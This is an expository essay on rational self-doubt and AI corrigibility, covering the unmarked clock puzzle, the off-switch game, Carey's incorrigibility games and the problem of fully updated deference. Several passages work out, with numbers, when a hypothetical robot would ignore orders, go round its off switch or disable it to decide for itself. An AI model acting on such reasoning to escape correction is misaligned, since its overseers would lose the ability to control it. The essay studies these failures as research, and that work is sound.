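An agent may doubt whether its degrees of belief are the rational ones for it to have, which is more specific than doubting its accuracy. Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, argues that such doubt can itself be rational.

You glance at an unnumbered clock whose minute hand moves in one-minute jumps. It looks like 12:17, but you can't tell neighbouring minutes apart by sight. Let H be the claim that the time is 12:16, 12:17 or 12:18. It seems reasonable to be 99 per cent confident in H and to spread that confidence evenly over the three times.

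Elga assumes that the rational spread always centres on the true time. If the time is 12:17, 99 per cent is exactly the right confidence to have in H. If it is 12:18, you should have spread your confidence over 12:17, 12:18 and 12:19, which would put only 66 per cent on H. You are therefore 99 per cent confident in H while being certain that this confidence is not too low and thinking that it is probably too high.

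That sounds like Elga's character Pangloss, who is 99 per cent confident that peace talks will succeed and knows that he is often too optimistic and never too pessimistic. Pangloss is plainly unreasonable. The principle that condemns him says that your probabilities should follow whichever ones you take to be rational. Write P for your probabilities and P′ for a set of probabilities that might be ideal for you. *Rational Reflection* requires

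$$P(H \mid P' \text{ is ideal}) = P'(H)$$

Your confidence in H should then be an average of the confidences that might be rational. For the clock, that is about (99 + 66 + 66) / 3, or 77 per cent.

Elga shows that this principle doesn't permit doubt about one's own rationality at all. Let H be the statement "P′ is ideal".

1. The left side becomes the probability that P′ is ideal, given that P′ is ideal, which is 1.
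2. So P′ must give probability 1 to its own being ideal.
3. This holds for every P′ that you think might be ideal. You must therefore be certain that rationality requires certainty about what is rational.

Elga argues against this by returning to the pilot who may be short of oxygen. This time, ground control warns the pilot, Bill, that there is a 99 per cent chance he is about to be affected. Luckily, his air stays normal, but he would still be overconfident if he felt sure that his beliefs were perfectly rational.

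Elga therefore replaces the principle with *New Rational Reflection*:

$$P(H \mid P' \text{ is ideal}) = P'(H \mid P' \text{ is ideal})$$

The change conditions P′ on the same information you are supposing. Substituting "P′ is ideal" for H now gives 1 = 1, so the contradiction disappears. The change also distinguishes your case from Pangloss's. If you learned that 66 per cent was the rational confidence in H, you could infer that the time was 12:16 or 12:18, which would make H true. Pangloss could make no such inference about the peace talks, and on learning that 66 per cent was rational he should move to roughly 66 per cent.

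Lewis's test gives the same result for the clock. Measured by squared error, your 99 per cent confidence in H has an expected error of about 0.01. The ideal confidence, whatever it turns out to be, has an expected error of about 0.08, because in two of the three likely cases it is only 66 per cent and H is true. So you can think your confidence in H is probably irrational and still expect it to be more accurate than the rational confidence.

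Bill's case is different, since a clear-headed Bill would probably be more accurate than an impaired one. But an impaired Bill can't simply adopt "whatever I would believe with enough oxygen" as his method. He can widen his safety margins or ask ground control to check his figures. Once he has done what he can, his doubt is stable, because he has no other method to switch to.

McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that ideal agents make only random errors, never systematic ones, and that the argument from the clock ignores this. If eyesight errs at random, it is natural to think that the rational belief depends on the image you received and not on the true time, so you might know exactly what you should believe. That would weaken the clock example but not Bill's case, because he doubts his reasoning and not his eyes. An embedded agent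 is always somewhat in Bill's position, since anything that can damage the robot's chip can damage its reasoning.

### Humility towards a maker

Bill could ask ground control for help, and the robot could ask its programmer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, who called an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". *Corrigibility*, an informal post, uses the word more broadly for AI systems that help their makers find and fix mistakes, stay informed and remain in control.

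Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the attitude that would make an agent welcome such help. Programmers see a new AI as unfinished and probably flawed, and want it to ask before it does anything large or strange. The hard problem is to build an agent that sees itself the same way. When it calculates that some act would be extremely good, it treats the calculation as possibly mistaken and shows it to the programmers. If it calculates that it already knows what they would say, it treats that as possibly mistaken too.

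Ordinary uncertainty about goals doesn't produce this attitude. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to its programmer caring most about speed and 0.4 to her caring most about fragile parcels. It can maximize the weighted average of the two goals without asking anyone. If its designers tell it that the right answer depends on her brain, a sufficiently powerful robot might dissect her brain to find it.

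An Arbital page describes the hope that corrigibility has a simple core, which would be the same for aliens building an AI with quite different values. An AI might find this core by imagining that it is prone to errors and is building a lesser AI, then asking how it would want that AI to behave. The page advises against relying on this core alone, since nobody could test whether an agent that defers while it is weak will still defer once it becomes far more intelligent. A reader asks whether such an agent would be limited to small steps until it was more certain of its target.

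### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to derive deference from ordinary expected utility. In their model, a robot wants whatever is good for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the act and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

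Suppose the delivery robot is considering a shortcut through a laboratory. The shortcut is worth +10 to the programmer with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the robot acts at once, it expects

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

If it asks a programmer who always decides correctly, she permits the shortcut when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the robot expects 0.6 × 10, or 6. Now suppose she decides wrongly at a rate e, whether the shortcut is good or bad. Asking is then worth

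$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

The robot does better by asking than by acting as long as e is below 0.4. Even without an instruction to obey, it accepts the off switch because the human has information it lacks.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a human who always decides correctly. The robot never expects to do worse by deferring to her, and it expects to do better if it thinks the act could be either good or bad. The proof requires her decision to depend on the act's value. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would do at least as well by choosing whichever it expected to be better, acting or stopping.

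The incentive shrinks as the robot grows surer. If p is its probability that the shortcut is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and asking is worth 10p − 10e. When p is at least 1/2, the robot should therefore ask only if e is below 1 − p, meaning that the programmer must be less likely to err than the robot is to be wrong about the shortcut. For a programmer who errs 5 per cent of the time:

| Robot's probability that the shortcut is good | Value of acting | Value of asking | Better choice |
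|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | Act |

A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by asking a perfect overseer and does worse by asking an imperfect one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that not asking is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

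They also consider an overseer who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If her chance of permitting an act worth U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), with β = 5, she errs about 12 per cent of the time when the stakes are 10 but just over 40 per cent of the time when they are 2. A robot that was 60 per cent sure would consult her when the stakes were 10 and bypass her when they were 2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and proves that five statistics are enough to determine what the robot will do.

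A designer might try to keep the robot deferential by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more options.

### When doubting oneself weakens deference

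The off-switch result is closely related to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent should never expect to lose by getting free information before it decides. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, examines the theorem's assumptions: the agent maximizes expected utility, learning changes nothing except its beliefs, and the agent is certain that it will update by conditioning on what it learns.

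Some designers may want agents that give extra weight to the worst case. Such agents sometimes prefer to avoid information because it might mislead them. Certainty about one's own updating is also hard to justify. Exact conditioning is so demanding that real machines can at best approximate it, and even that can be intractable. Neth adds that an agent that knows it is a physical system should expect its updating to go wrong sometimes. If it gives such errors any probability above zero, it should turn down free information in some situations.

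Two kinds of humility can conflict here. A robot that doubts its own reasoning has a reason to consult the programmer, but it may also doubt that it will use her answer correctly. Suppose she never errs about the shortcut, but the robot expects to mix up "yes" and "no" with probability d. Asking is then worth 6 − 10d, so the robot acts without her if d is high enough.

Even slight doubt about its own reliability can lead an already confident robot to act without asking. In one of Neth's examples, an AI assistant called Rob can book a hotel for Alice, and it thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. If Rob misheard her answer with probability d, asking would be worth 40.5 − 41d, which falls below 40 once d passes about 1.2 per cent. Humility about its own mind therefore doesn't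 automatically make a robot defer to others.

### Errors that the doubt doesn't cover

A robot may be uncertain about its goal and still be certain of something false. Carey (2017) explores this possibility through a series of small games in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework that includes the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's goal by watching her.

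In one game, the robot can take a safe act worth 1 or a risky act worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which, so the risky act is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot computes 2 + 52θ instead, which gives 2 or 54. This robot is uncertain about θ, as it should be under the theory, but it calculates a higher value for the risky act either way, so nothing the human says about θ can change its choice.

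In 5 per cent of cases, the robot has the sign error and θ is 1. The human then loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all cases. Since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average whatever orders she gives. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it.

Carey then tries several repairs.

- The programmer hard-codes the robot to stop when told. The human orders the safe act and stops any robot that takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can go round the place where the switch works, a faulty one does so.
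- She gives the robot a large reward for being off. A working robot then shuts down too, and the human gets nothing from either.
- She pays the robot, when it shuts down, whatever it expected to earn once it had reached the switch. The robot then accepts the switch if avoiding it has a small cost, but avoids it if it can gain slightly, for instance by using the switch's parts for something else.

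The deference theorem does not hold in any of these games because it assumes that the robot updates on a correct model. Carey argues that this is the wrong assumption for an off switch, which people need most when their other precautions have failed. He would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify than on the entire prior and reward function being correct. His hard-coded game supports this preference, but the module works only while the robot can't bypass it.

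### Fully updated deference

Even a robot with a correct model could bypass the switch, study the programmer until it knew what she wanted, and then decide for itself instead of asking her. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this as an obstacle to basing corrigibility on uncertainty about values. The robot defers because the programmer knows something it doesn't, so it no longer has that reason to defer once it has learned everything she could teach it.

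In the shortcut example, this can happen early. Suppose the programmer errs at a rate of 0.1, so asking her is worth 5. If the robot could instead disable the switch, read her old messages and then judge the shortcut with an error rate of 0.05, that would be worth 5.5. The robot would therefore disable the switch before it had read the messages. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model, which treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information.

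A designer could try to stop the robot from learning too much, and some ambiguity arises without any effort. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses robots that infer a person's goal from her acts, and finds a limit on how much one act can reveal when it would be best under more than one goal. Suppose an act is the single best one under the programmer's true goal but ties with one other act under a different goal, and that she breaks ties at random each time. A robot that began with equal probabilities for the two goals would raise its probability for the true goal to 2/3 after seeing the act once, and to 8/9 after seeing it three times, so the ambiguity only delays the problem. Making her behaviour completely uninformative would remove the problem, but then the robot would also learn nothing from her pressing the switch. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the robot has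 no reason to wait and can act on the average over the remaining possibilities.

One reply is that if the robot has truly learned what the programmer wants, it will do it, and she has no need to correct it. This is right when the robot's model includes the truth. When it doesn't, as with Carey's sign error, the robot becomes confident in a mistake and stops listening just when she needs to intervene. The two cases can look the same to the robot. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains that this matters to people who want corrigible AI because nobody realistically expects to build an AI that deserves to be left in charge on the first attempt, or even the thousandth.

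The robot might instead reserve some probability for its whole model being wrong. By the rule from the off-switch game, a robot with 1 per cent doubt about an act will defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. To defer to a programmer who errs 5 per cent of the time, it would have to keep more than 5 per cent doubt about every such act, whatever it had learned. If its evidence supports only 1 per cent, it will conclude that it should drop the extra doubt, so the attitude fails the stability test. This is why Arbital calls for a sense of being wrong that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over", though nobody has defined one precisely.

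### Which kinds of humility last

| Kind of humility | What it rests on | What happens as the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Not claiming a proof of one's own consistency | A theorem, for any consistent agent with enough arithmetic | It remains |
| Doubting that one's beliefs are the rational ones | Evidence of possible error | It shrinks with a good record but needn't vanish |
| Staying unsure of one's choice while deciding | A design choice | It remains while the agent sees what certainty would cost |
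| Correcting an arbitrary prior | A design choice, or a principle such as Hanson's | It remains if the maker built in the correction |
| Deferring because the overseer knows more | A theorem with conditions | It erodes as the agent catches up |
| Obeying a hard-coded off switch | A design choice | It remains until the agent finds a way round |

An agent can find its own reason to keep one of the design choices but not another. A robot that understands the five-and-ten problem can see that proving its own choice too early could leave it with the smaller bill, so it has a reason to keep the habit of comparing its options first. Good's theorem doesn't imply that it should seek that proof early, because here learning can change what the robot does as well as what it believes. A robot made on heads has no such reason to correct its 2/3, so it will endorse the correction only if the programmer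 built that habit in.

The hard-coded switch isn't stable in the sense defined here, because a robot with a faulty goal would remove it if that were easy. The switch protects the programmer only because it doesn't depend on the robot's agreement.
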